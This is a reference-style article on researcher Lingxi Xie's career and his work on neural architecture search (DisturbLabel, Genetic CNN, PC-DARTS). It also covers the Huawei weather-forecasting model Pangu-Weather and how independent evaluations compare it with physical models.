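# Lingxi Xie (谢凌曦): career, research and views on artificial general intelligence

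## Who is Lingxi Xie, and how did he come to Huawei?

Lingxi Xie (谢凌曦) is a Chinese researcher in computer vision, which builds programs to interpret images and video. He published first from Tsinghua University in Beijing, then with Alan Yuille's group in the United States, and from about 2019 with colleagues at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and computing company. His most frequent co-author has been Qi Tian. Most of his papers are about designing and training programs that recognise what is in a picture. He is also second author of the 2023 *Nature* paper on Pangu-Weather, Huawei's weather-forecasting model. That year he led a paper on what computer vision lacks to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an algorithm that can do any intellectual task a human or other animal can.

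### Some terms

A computer vision program takes in the numbers that make up a picture and returns information about it. In image classification, it gives the whole picture one label. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and names what is inside, and in segmentation, it assigns every pixel to an object or to a background such as sky. Some of Xie's earliest papers use hand-designed features, which are fixed rules for turning a patch of an image into a list of numbers. From 2016 on, his papers mostly use neural networks.

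A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Researchers train one by feeding it examples, measuring the error in its answers, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce it. *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) represents what the system must learn as a function, a = π(s), where s is what the system observes and a is what it does in response. For a classifier, s is the picture and a is the label. The network approximates the true relationship between the two from the examples, so nobody needs to know it.

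Examples with correct answers take a lot of work to produce, because people usually have to supply the answers. Pre-training reduces that work because researchers first train a model on broad data and then need far fewer examples to adapt it to a particular task. *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), on which Xie is the fourth of six authors, examines a problem that can arise when adapting models already trained on pictures and text together. One way to adapt such a model is to learn a prompt, a string of numbers that stands in for a written instruction, from a few examples of the new task. The model may then overfit, doing well on those examples but badly on categories they don't include.

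The transformer is a neural network design that learns which parts of its input should influence which others. Older vision networks are mostly convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters over the picture, so a single layer mixes only nearby pixels. A transformer can directly connect patches in opposite corners of the picture, and it computes the weight of each connection from the content of the two patches. Xie and colleagues point out that such designs let researchers train one model on several kinds of data, including pictures and text.

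### From Tsinghua to the United States

The earliest entry on Xie's page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, is a 2012 conference paper with Tian and Bo Zhang on combining different kinds of image features. Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua, co-directed an AI research group in its computer science department. Xie published seven journal and conference papers from 2012 to 2014, all as first author, with Tian and Zhang later in the author list. They cover classifying images and searching large collections of them, for instance for logos or near-duplicates. Jingdong Wang first wrote with Xie in 2014, on a paper about recognising indoor scenes, and they have nine journal and conference papers together, the last from 2017.

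Xie holds a doctorate, and he seems to have written these papers as a doctoral student, with Zhang as his most likely supervisor. His student status and supervisor are inferences, because bibliographies such as dblp don't record degrees or appointments. Tian also co-wrote as many of the early papers as Zhang.

Xie and Yuille first appeared together as authors in November 2015, on a preprint (a paper posted online without waiting for peer review) about judging the quality of artificially enlarged photographs. Xie's circle of co-authors changed over more than a year, and the change was complete by 2017. In 2016 he wrote two conference papers with Tian, Wang and Yuille, but developed DisturbLabel, a training method, with Tian, Wang and others without Yuille. All seven of his 2017 conference papers include Yuille, and only one includes Tian. Xie and Yuille wrote one of the seven, Genetic CNN,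 alone.

Xie began working on medical imaging in these years. With Yuille and Elliot K. Fishman, he worked mainly on finding the pancreas and its cysts and tumours in abdominal CT scans. The three co-authored eight journal and conference papers from 2017 to 2020.

### Huawei

Xie's preprints date his next move more precisely. In April 2019 he posted two with Yuille and two with Tian. He posted nine more between June and December, eight of them with Tian and none with Yuille. Papers appear after the work is done, so Xie may well have changed jobs some months before his co-authors changed.

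*PC-DARTS* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019), a paper on making the automatic design of neural networks more efficient, lists Xie and Tian at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the company's AI research laboratory, and the lead author, Yuhui Xu, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The paper was first posted in July 2019, but these affiliations come from the 2020 conference version, which has a slightly shorter title. Xie was therefore at the laboratory by 2020, and probably by 2019.

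Xie also worked at Huawei outside Noah's Ark Lab. From September 2020 to June 2023 he and Tian advised Chufeng Tang, a doctoral student from Tsinghua, during an internship at Huawei Cloud, the company's cloud-computing business. It is unclear whether Xie moved between units or the company reorganised the one he was in. In June 2023 he and his colleagues gave their affiliation only as Huawei. He and Tian were still posting papers together in October 2025, which is consistent with his still working there but does not establish it.

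Xie most likely came to Huawei through Tian. The two had written papers together since 2012. They nearly stopped while Xie was working with Yuille, with two joint journal and conference papers in 2017 and none in 2018, and resumed around the time both began listing Huawei as their affiliation. The papers can't show who recruited whom, but their long partnership probably played a part.

### Co-authors and author order

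The table covers the journal and conference papers in dblp up to 9 December 2025. It excludes preprints because most later became papers that are already counted.

| Years | Papers | Xie first author | With Tian | With Yuille |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| 2017–2018 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2019 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2020–2025 | 111 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| All | 161 | 20 | 120 | 26 |

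Tian is thus a co-author of about three quarters of Xie's journal and conference papers. Xie published two papers with Yuille after 2019. The first, a 2020 article on CT scans, looks like the end of earlier work. The second, a 2023 article on a component of neural networks, seems to reflect continuing contact between them.

The first-authorship column is informative because computer vision papers do not usually list their authors alphabetically. By custom, the first author did most of the work, often as a student or an intern, and the last is a senior person who heads the group or supervised the project. Up to 2016, Xie was the first author of almost every paper. From 2018 to 2025 he was first on 2 of 135 papers, second on 68 and last on none. The second author is often the person who guides a younger colleague from week to week while someone more senior runs the group.

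Tang's internship fits this reading but also shows its limits. Tang and Xie co-wrote two papers in those years with Tian and Xiaolin Hu, who was Tang's doctoral supervisor at Tsinghua. Tang is first author and Xie second on both, but Hu is last on the 2022 paper and Tian on the 2023 paper, so the last position does not identify a single head of the project. At the start of Xie's career, the last author was likewise Zhang on some papers and Tian on others.

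Author order also doesn't show how much each person contributed. A second author may have had the central idea and written half the text, or may only have come to meetings and corrected drafts. This matters most for Pangu-Weather, which lists Kaifeng Bi first among six authors, Xie second and Tian last. The order alone doesn't justify calling it Xie's model or dismissing his role.

The few later works that Xie led are a better guide to his own judgement. They are the CT article of 2020, a survey of neural architecture search (letting an algorithm choose a neural network's structure instead of designing it by hand) published in a journal in 2022, and two preprints, *What Is Considered Complete for Visual Recognition?* from 2021 and the AGI paper from 2023. As of December 2025, dblp listed no journal or conference version of either preprint. Xie's role in the AGI paper is clearer, because it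 identifies him as the leading author and Tian as the corresponding author, who answers to readers for the paper.

Qixiang Ye is Xie's other regular collaborator from the Huawei years. Their first paper together, in 2019, was on detecting prohibited items in X-ray images of luggage, and they have now co-written fourteen journal and conference papers, several of them with Tian. *Learnable Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network can learn new categories from a few examples without forgetting the old ones. Xie is its third author, Tian its fifth and Ye its last. More recently, Xie's work with Ye has become somewhat separate from his work with Tian. Ye co-wrote five of the seven papers that Xie published without Tian in 2024 and 2025.

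The dblp bibliography lists 54 journal articles, 107 conference papers and 141 preprints under Xie's name, but adding them up would count much of the work two or three times. PC-DARTS, for example, appears as a 2019 preprint, a 2020 conference paper and a longer 2021 journal article. The list is also incomplete, since *Xie, Lingxi*, ML Anthology's narrower catalogue of 87 conference and workshop papers, includes one from 2020 and one from 2025 that dblp lacks.

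The list may also include a paper that isn't his. *Dumpling GNN*, a preprint posted in October 2024 by Shengjie Xu and a Lingxi Xie, predicts the activity of the toxic component in antibody-drug conjugates, medicines that use an antibody to carry a drug to its target. Xu appears nowhere else on the list, none of Xie's regular co-authors took part, and although Xie worked on CT scans for years, none of his other publications concern drug chemistry. The author is quite possibly a different person with the same name, and the paper should not count as his without further evidence.

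## What did his vision research contribute?

Xie's main contribution to computer vision is probably his work on neural architecture search. He and Yuille wrote one of the earlier papers on it in 2017. At Huawei he helped to greatly reduce the computation the search needs, and then led a survey of why low-computation searches often pick poor networks. His earlier work, including DisturbLabel, was on how to train hand-designed networks.

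### DisturbLabel

Networks often overfit by memorising their training pictures. One common remedy is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) took the more unusual approach of deliberately giving the network some wrong answers. Xie did this work as an intern at Microsoft Research.

Each time a picture comes up in a small training batch, DisturbLabel has a probability α (the noise rate) of replacing its label with one drawn at random from all the classes. The draw can return the true label, so with C classes the expected share of wrong labels is α × (C − 1)/C. With 10 classes and a noise rate of 10%, that share is 9%, or 1% for each of the nine wrong classes.

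The program makes a new random draw in each pass, so a picture with a wrong label in one pass will most likely have its true label in the next. The network therefore gains little from memorising any single picture's label, while features common to a whole class remain useful.

The table gives percentage error rates on new pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Augmentation means adding cropped and mirrored copies of the training pictures.

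| Training method | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, larger network with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.86 | 22.50 | 9.29 |
| Dropout | 0.68 | 19.42 | 7.08 |
| DisturbLabel | 0.66 | 20.26 | 7.93 |
| Both | 0.63 | 19.18 | 6.98 |

DisturbLabel clearly works better than no regularization. But dropout alone did better on CIFAR-10, and adding DisturbLabel to it lowered the error by less than a quarter of a percentage point in every case. DisturbLabel helped most when training examples were scarce. With only 600 training images of digits, it cut the error from 10.92% to 6.38%.

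The gain was also small on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. The share of pictures the network got wrong on its first guess (the top-1 error) fell from 43.1% to 42.8%. Xie and his co-authors weakened dropout in the same experiment to avoid regularising the network too strongly, so the label noise may not account for the whole difference.

One experiment helps explain why DisturbLabel works. Instead of using random wrong labels, Xie and colleagues gave the network the same blurred label every time, such as 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the others. This label equals the average of DisturbLabel's labels, but using it gave almost the same results as ordinary training, so the benefit must come from the randomness. The researchers suggest that the final network behaves like an average of many networks because each training pass uses slightly different labels.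 The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

At a noise rate of 50%, the networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than at 10% or 20%. *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization* (2021) describes a later variant that changes only the labels the network already predicts with confidence, on the hypothesis that these cause the overfitting.

### Genetic CNN

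Unlike DisturbLabel, which doesn't change the structure of the network, *Genetic CNN* (Xie and Yuille, 2017) uses an algorithm that imitates evolution to choose part of that structure. Xie and Yuille weren't the first to automate the design of modern networks. They cite earlier work by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le that used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. That approach took an enormous amount of computation. *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that such early methods took up to 22,400 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

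Genetic CNN divides a convolutional network into stages and searches only over the connections inside each stage. Each stage has a few numbered nodes, which each perform one convolution and can receive input only from lower-numbered nodes. One bit records whether each possible connection exists. A stage with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so stages of 3, 4 and 5 nodes need 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 bits, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 candidate networks.

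The best network from one of the searches begins with the bits 1-01. The first bit connects node 1 to node 2. The other two bits mean that node 3 receives no input from node 1 but does receive the output of node 2, so this stage is a simple chain.

The search starts with 20 random strings. The program builds the network that each string describes, trains it from scratch and measures its accuracy. It then makes a new generation of 20 strings:

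- Selection draws 20 strings from the old generation, and the same string can come up more than once. The chance of drawing a string is proportional to how far its accuracy exceeds that of the worst one, so the worst string always disappears.
- Crossover takes two strings and sometimes swaps a whole stage between them. Swapping whole stages preserves any arrangement that works well within one.
- Mutation flips each bit with a probability of 5%, which comes to about one bit in a string of 19.

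After 50 generations, the program had trained at most 1,020 different networks, or about 0.2% of the candidates. The search took about 17 GPU-days on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy rose from 74.39% to 76.58%, and the best from 75.96% to 77.06%.

These accuracies are low because Xie and Yuille kept the networks thin to reduce the computation the search required. When they widened the best one, its error on CIFAR-10 was 7.10%, compared with 8.18% for a widened version of the best network from the random first generation. On ImageNet its top-1 error was 27.87%, slightly below the 28.5% of VGGNet-16, a popular hand-designed network, but well above the 23.0% of the much deeper ResNet-152.

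The search itself added rather little. Xie and Yuille also tested a thin network with all 19 connections switched on, which requires no search, and it reached 76.84%. The search took 17 GPU-days and improved on this by 0.22 percentage points, although the evolved network also needed less computation. The paper matters more for its compact way of describing a network, and for showing that evolution could find reasonable designs with a small fraction of the computation used by the early reinforcement-learning methods.

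### PC-DARTS

Most of those 17 GPU-days went into training networks that the program then discarded. Weight sharing avoids this waste by training one large super-network that contains all the candidates. Suppose a network has ten connections, and each can use any of eight operations, such as a convolution or copying the input. The super-network needs only 80 components, which can form 8¹⁰, or about a billion, different networks.

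DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2019, turns the choice among operations into a matter of degree. Each connection applies all the candidate operations to its input x and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σₒ wₒ · o(x), where wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Here o stands for an operation and αₒ is its adjustable score. The formula for wₒ turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Researchers call the search differentiable because a small change in a score makes a small change in the network's error, so the program can improve the scores gradually, the same way it trains the rest of the network. At the end, the program keeps the highest-scoring operation on each connection and the two strongest inputs to each node. The researchers then train the resulting network from scratch.

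The drawback is that this takes a lot of memory. With eight candidate operations, the program must store eight outputs for every connection, so the graphics processor can handle only small batches of images. Small batches slow the search down. They also make it less reliable, because the differences between operations are often slight and hard to detect from a few images.

Xu and colleagues reduced the load by sending only some of the channels through the candidate operations. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a layer produces, each recording a different feature of the picture. On CIFAR-10, PC-DARTS sends a quarter of the channels through all eight operations and copies the rest unchanged. This cut memory use by almost three quarters and let them raise the batch size from 64 to 256.

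Partial channels also reduce a bias toward operations with nothing to learn, such as copying the input. These operations give consistent results from the start, whereas convolutions begin badly and improve with training, so the simple operations can build up a lead that the convolutions never overcome. When most channels bypass the choice between operations, an early lead has less effect on the rest of the network.

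But the sample of channels changes during the search, which makes the choice of connections unstable. Edge normalisation corrects this by giving each connection its own weight, independent of which operation currently has the highest weight. The program multiplies the connection weight by the operation weight to select what to keep.

The next table shows what each change contributed. The ImageNet errors are top-1 errors after a short final training.

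| Partial channels | Edge normalisation | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 search (GPU-days) | ImageNet error | ImageNet search (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.00% | 0.4 | 26.8% | 7.7 |
| No | Yes | 2.82% | 0.4 | 26.3% | 7.7 |
| Yes | No | 2.67% | 0.1 | 26.2% | 3.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.57% | 0.1 | 25.8% | 3.8 |

Longer final training reduced the ImageNet error to 24.2%, which Xu and his co-authors reported as the best result at the time for a network small enough for mobile devices. The more accurate version of DARTS had an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, after one GPU-day of search, and 26.7% on ImageNet.

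The 2.57% error slightly overstates the method's typical accuracy, because Xu and colleagues ran the search five times and used held-out training pictures to choose the best result. The five networks had errors between 2.57% and 2.75%, averaging 2.67%, and the five searches took 0.5 GPU-days instead of 0.1. The average error is still lower than that of DARTS, and the search still takes less computing time. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) still lists PC-DARTS among the few methods that made DARTS significantly faster.

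### The optimization gap

While testing PC-DARTS, Xu, Xie and their co-authors noticed that a better-trained super-network did not always yield a better final network. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) named this problem the optimization gap and centred their survey, *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, on it. A super-network learns to do well on average across all the networks inside it, which share the same weights, but a researcher wants to know how well one of those networks would do with weights trained only for it.

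The survey gives an example from earlier work in which a super-network classified about 90% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly. When the researchers kept only the operations the search had selected and did not retrain the network, accuracy often fell below 20%. Retraining repairs the weights but not a bad choice of operations, and the search chose them without any information about how the network would perform once the others were removed.

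Xie and colleagues describe the gap as noise added to each candidate's true accuracy. If two candidates truly differ by half a percentage point and the noise is two points, the search may easily pick the worse one. Some researchers have measured the effect by ranking networks with a super-network, then training each network separately and ranking them again. For networks of similar complexity, the correlation between the two rankings was often close to zero.

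The gap has several causes. DARTS adjusts its scores using an approximation, and the adjustment can go in the wrong direction even in a toy example. The search can favour operations that learn quickly over those that are better in the end. Discarding all but the strongest operations changes the network abruptly. The final network also often differs in size from the one used in the search. PC-DARTS, for example, searches with 8 repeated blocks and builds its final CIFAR-10 network from 20. The survey reviews remedies for each cause, but its authors think some gap is inevitable as long as so many networks share weights.

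Other researchers had already asked whether the searches achieved anything. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked networks at random and stopped training the weak ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading weight-sharing method, on an image benchmark and a language benchmark. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five image collections and found that they rarely produced a network much better than the average one in their search space. Most of the recent gains in accuracy seemed to come from better ways of training the final network.

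The optimization gap can explain much of this. If the noise is larger than the differences between candidates, choosing by score is not much better than choosing at random. Researchers had also filled the search spaces with good components, so a random choice was usually a decent network. Random search is also stronger than it sounds, because the best of 20 random networks is on average in about the top 5%.

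This criticism applies to Xie's own papers too. The results tables for Genetic CNN and PC-DARTS don't include a random search with the same budget. For Genetic CNN, the fair comparison would have been the best of 1,020 random networks, not the best of the 20 in the first generation. In the survey, Xie and colleagues conceded that results in the two most popular search spaces, including the one that PC-DARTS uses, showed no significant advantage over random search with a reasonable number of trials.

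The criticism does not apply to every kind of search, however. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), Bender, Liu and colleagues compared weight sharing with random search on increasingly large and difficult search spaces, and found realistic tasks on which weight sharing was substantially better. This makes sense, since good networks are harder to find by chance in a large and varied space.

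Xie and his co-authors had reached a similar conclusion by July 2020. They thought that research on architecture search had slowed down and most urgently needed larger, more flexible search spaces. They wanted spaces with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate architectures, while the largest they knew of had at most about 10¹⁷⁰. They also expected weight sharing to remain the main search method.

They were right about the spaces but largely wrong about the method. Much of the newer research uses large language models, which write and edit a network's code and so don't need a fixed set of operations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had AI agents propose designs, run the experiments and analyse the results. In 1,773 experiments, the agents found 105 state-of-the-art designs for linear attention, which needs less computation than the standard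 way a transformer connects parts of its input. By October 2026, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) was applying teams of agents to the same problem.

The older approach is still used, but more narrowly. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used a learned architecture search to shrink a model from 120 billion to 74 billion parameters. The survey had pointed out that compression and architecture search are nearly the same mathematical problem. PC-DARTS is now mainly a standard baseline. It is one of seven methods in *confopt* (2025), a software library for testing differentiable searches. *LESS* (2026) presents a search that takes minutes, but still retrains its CIFAR networks with the same depth, width and number of passes as PC-DARTS.

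### Detection, medical imaging, language models and moving scenes

Xie also co-wrote papers on object detection, medical imaging, language models and the rendering of moving scenes. *CenterNet* (Duan, Bai and colleagues, 2019), on which he is third of six authors, detects each object by three key points instead of two, which helps to weed out false boxes. Its average precision, a combined measure of finding objects and placing boxes accurately, was 47.0% on the MS-COCO benchmark, at least 4.9 points above earlier single-stage detectors. With Yuille and Fishman, Xie worked on segmenting the pancreas, which is difficult because it fills only a small part of a CT scan. *A Fixed-Point Model for Pancreas Segmentation in Abdominal CT Scans* (2016) uses a first estimate of the organ's position to crop the scan, then repeats the segmentation on the smaller region. On 82 scans, this improved the overlap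 with the correct outline by more than 4% over the previous best method. Xie is second of six authors on the group's 2018 paper about segmenting small organs. *QA-LoRA* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023), on which he is second of nine authors, adapts large language models while storing their weights at low precision, for example in 4 bits each. The adaptation can then be merged into the compressed model without losing accuracy. *4D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Dynamic Scene Rendering* (Wu, Yi and colleagues, 2023), on which Xie is fourth of nine authors, represents a moving scene as a cloud of soft blobs that shift and change shape over time, and can draw it in real time at high resolution. Others have since made the technique much faster, and *1000+ FPS 4D Gaussian Splatting for Dynamic Scene Rendering* (2025) reports more than 1,000 frames a second.

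## How does Pangu-Weather work, and how good was it?

Pangu-Weather is a set of four neural networks that forecast global weather by learning from past records instead of solving physical equations. Kaifeng Bi, Xie, Hengheng Zhang, Xin Chen, Xiaotao Gu and Tian posted a preprint about it in November 2022, and *Nature* published their paper in July 2023. They reported in the preprint that Pangu-Weather was the first AI system to beat conventional forecasts on every variable they compared. Later tests confirmed that it could compete with the best physical model, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) found that it had little or no overall lead. The preprint doesn't state what Xie or any other author contributed.

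### Learning from past weather

A conventional forecasting program starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate what happens next. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations at each point. Clouds and other processes too small for the grid need approximate formulas, which introduce errors. With grid points 0.25° apart, or about 28 km at the equator, a ten-day forecast can take hours on hundreds of supercomputer nodes.

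Pangu-Weather learns from examples instead. In each one, the input is the weather at one moment, and the correct answer is the weather a fixed number of hours later. The answers are already in the records, so nobody has to label anything.

These records come from ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by blending observations with short forecasts from a physical model. Physics therefore still enters Pangu-Weather through its training data. Huawei mentions 43 years of data in its announcement, carried in AAP's *Prestigious science journal Nature publishes paper about Pangu Weather AI Model*, which is how much the researchers downloaded. They trained the networks on 39 years, from 1979 to 2017, used 2019 for checks during development, and kept 2018, 2020 and 2021 for testing.

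### A transformer for the atmosphere

The grid has 1,440 points around the globe and 721 from pole to pole. At each point, Pangu-Weather takes in five variables at 13 heights: temperature, humidity, two components of the wind, and geopotential, which indicates the height at which the air has a given pressure. At the surface, it takes in four more: temperature, two wind components and sea-level pressure. That makes 69 numbers per point, or nearly 72 million for the globe. The network also receives fixed maps of terrain, soil type, and land and sea.

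Earlier AI systems often treated the atmosphere as a two-dimensional image. Bi and colleagues added height as a third dimension because neighbouring parts of the atmosphere affect each other differently at different heights, and processes such as convection move air up and down.

The network first cuts the data into 521,280 blocks, most of them four grid points wide, four long and two levels deep. Connecting every block to every other would take more than 270 billion connections, so the transformer connects blocks only within windows of up to 144 blocks. It shifts the windows by half their size from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. This scheme comes from the Swin transformer, a network for images.

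Within a window, the transformer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = SoftMax(QKᵀ/√D + B)V

The term QKᵀ/√D scores how relevant each block is to each other block, based on their contents. D is the length of the lists of numbers being compared. B adjusts the scores according to position. SoftMax turns the adjusted scores into weights by the same formula as in DARTS, and the network uses the weights to combine the information in V.

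In the Swin transformer, B depends only on where two patches lie relative to each other. This works well for photographs, because a cat looks much the same in any corner, but less well for weather maps. At 60° north, a 0.25° step in longitude covers half the distance it does at the equator, and typical winds and temperatures vary with latitude and height. Bi and colleagues therefore gave the network separate position terms for different latitudes and heights. Longitudes share the same terms because the spacing along a line of latitude is even. The first layer has about 527 times as many position terms as it would with the Swin method, but the network learned faster.

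*ArchesWeatherGen* describes this as the typical approach in the field, in which researchers take a network from computer vision and build in some knowledge of the atmosphere. The approach helps explain how a group of vision researchers could enter weather forecasting.

### Why four networks are better than one

A network that predicts six hours ahead must run 28 times to forecast a week, with each output used as the next input. Each step adds some error to the errors from earlier steps, and nothing in the network enforces the physical laws that might limit them. A one-hour network needs 168 steps for the same week, and a 24-hour network needs only seven. When Bi and colleagues tested this on data from March 2018, the one-hour network lost accuracy fastest.

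A network that only forecasts 24 hours ahead can't predict this afternoon's weather, so the researchers trained separate networks for 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The program always takes the longest step that still fits. It reaches 56 hours with 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1, which is five steps instead of the 56 it would need with the 1-hour network alone.

A 72-hour forecast takes three steps but a 71-hour forecast takes eight, so the 71-hour forecast is less accurate for variables such as surface temperature. Bi and colleagues note that users can easily avoid this by starting from the weather an hour earlier and forecasting 72 hours. They did not train networks for gaps longer than a day because longer gaps are much harder to learn.

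FourCastNet, an earlier AI system with the same grid spacing, dealt with the problem by training its network on two consecutive steps. This doubles the memory needed during training, which limits the network's size.

### Speed and accuracy

Each of the four networks took 16 days to train on 192 GPUs, or about 12,300 GPU-days in total. Accuracy was still improving when the computing budget ran out. Once trained, the system computes a 24-hour step in 1.4 seconds on one GPU, so a week's forecast takes about ten seconds. Bi and colleagues say it is more than 10,000 times as fast as ECMWF's physical model.

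The table gives root mean square errors for 2018. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count heavily. The 500 hPa level is about 5.5 km up, and the 850 hPa level about 1.5 km.

| Variable | Physical model, 3 days | Pangu-Weather, 3 days | Physical model, 5 days | Pangu-Weather, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 152.8 | 134.5 | 333.7 | 296.7 |
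| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 1.37 | 1.14 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 1.34 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| East–west wind at 10 m (m/s) | 1.94 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 2.53 |

Pangu-Weather's errors are 11% to 22% lower. For the two upper-air variables, this means it can forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead with the same accuracy.

But the test favoured Pangu-Weather, which both started from ERA5 and was tested against it. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) notes that forecasters can't start from ERA5 because it is not available in real time. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, add that a reanalysis may contain information that was not available to physical models when their forecasts were made. Pangu-Weather was also trained to reproduce one particular reconstruction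 of the weather, which physical models are not designed to do.

ECMWF ran a fairer test on its own computers. Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, started both Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physical model from the Centre's operational analysis, its working estimate of the current weather. In the northern winter of 2022–23, Pangu-Weather's upper-air forecasts beyond three days were about as accurate as those of the physical model, one of the world's leading ones, even though Pangu-Weather used a grid three times as coarse. The starting conditions may not fully explain why the lead reported in the preprint had disappeared, because ECMWF had also updated its physical model since 2018 and nobody had adapted Pangu-Weather to the operational analysis.

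Results were similar against measurements on the ground. *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (2023) compared forecasts with readings from Norwegian weather stations and found Pangu-Weather slightly better than ECMWF's models at predicting temperature and slightly worse at predicting wind speed.

Pangu-Weather is also fast enough to run many forecasts from slightly different starting points. Bi and colleagues averaged 100 such forecasts, which made one-day forecasts slightly worse but cut the seven-day error by 10% for geopotential at 500 hPa and by 15% for surface wind.

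### Tropical cyclones

To follow a cyclone, Bi and colleagues looked every six hours for the point of lowest sea-level pressure near its last position, and checked features such as the rotation of the air around it. Across 88 named cyclones in 2018, Pangu-Weather's average position error was 120 km after three days and 196 km after five, compared with 162 km and 272 km for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. For Typhoon Yutu, Pangu-Weather predicted six days before landfall that the storm would reach the Philippines. The ECMWF forecast first showed it turning north-east, and was corrected more than 48 hours later.

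In an ECMWF study, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues looked at cyclones from the same year and found a much smaller difference. Pangu-Weather's position errors were larger on the first day and slightly smaller after the second, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The two studies used different starting data and different sets of storms, so they don't directly contradict each other. The ECMWF study is the better guide to how Pangu-Weather would have performed in daily use.

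Pangu-Weather forecast storm strength poorly. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted central pressure was often 50 hPa too high, which makes a dangerous storm look far weaker. They blame the training data, ERA5, whose coarse grid blurs the centres of cyclones, and expect better data to help. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that an older physical model that started from ERA5 and ran on a similarly coarse grid predicted storm strength better than Pangu-Weather did.

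### Other limits

Pangu-Weather's maps are smoother than those of the physical model, and its training helps to explain why. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 m/s to one of two towns and calm to the other, and nobody can tell which. A forecast of 10 m/s for both has a squared error of 100 in each town. A forecast of 20 m/s for one town and calm for the other is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 400 in each town the other half, so its average is 200. The 10 m/s forecast scores better, although that outcome can't happen. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, criticise the usual error scores for rewarding smooth fields in this way.

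Bi and colleagues reply that the physical model's fine detail is not necessarily correct, and that Pangu-Weather has the lower overall error. That is a fair defence for everyday temperatures but a weaker one for storms, where the detail matters most. The ECMWF evaluation found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts did not become smoother further into the future, but they did have a systematic error that grew almost steadily with each day of the forecast.

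The preprint also shows that Pangu-Weather tends to underestimate extreme values, increasingly so at longer range, and attributes this to errors building up from step to step. The physical model underestimates extremes too, and for surface wind it did worse than Pangu-Weather up to three days ahead. In the ECMWF tests, Pangu-Weather was better than the physical model at picking out unusually hot summer days in Europe, once the evaluators had allowed for its systematic error.

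Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain. Bi and colleagues chose variables they could compare with ECMWF's published forecasts, and memory limits kept them from using everything in ERA5. They also note that reanalyses are less reliable for precipitation. These are sensible reasons to leave rain out of a first system, but many users want a rain forecast most.

Pangu-Weather also needs an analysis of the current weather to start from, which a forecasting centre produces from observations and a physical model. The 10,000-fold speed-up covers only the forecast that follows. The preprint thanks ECMWF for its data and says that without them the research "would never become possible".

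### Pangu-Weather since 2023

ECMWF put Pangu-Weather's forecasts on its website in the summer of 2023, as Zhang Tong reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In March 2024, Huawei Cloud (2024) announced a regional version for Shenzhen, which makes five-day forecasts at a resolution of 3 km.

By then other AI systems had overtaken the original. GraphCast, which uses a mesh over the globe instead of a map grid, beats the physical model on 90% of the measures in its tests, according to *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*. For temperature at 850 hPa, *Learning to Advect* (2026) ranks Pangu-Weather above the physical model but below GraphCast and another AI system, FuXi.

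ECMWF now has its own AI system, AIFS, which became fully operational in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding physical constraints substantially improved its precipitation forecasts. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physical model's for most variables. Pangu-Weather only matched an older version of that model, so AIFS is very probably more accurate than Pangu-Weather. A second version of AIFS followed in May 2026, and ECMWF says it adds forecasts of waves and snow cover. However, AI systems still mostly depend on ERA5 and on analyses from physical models.

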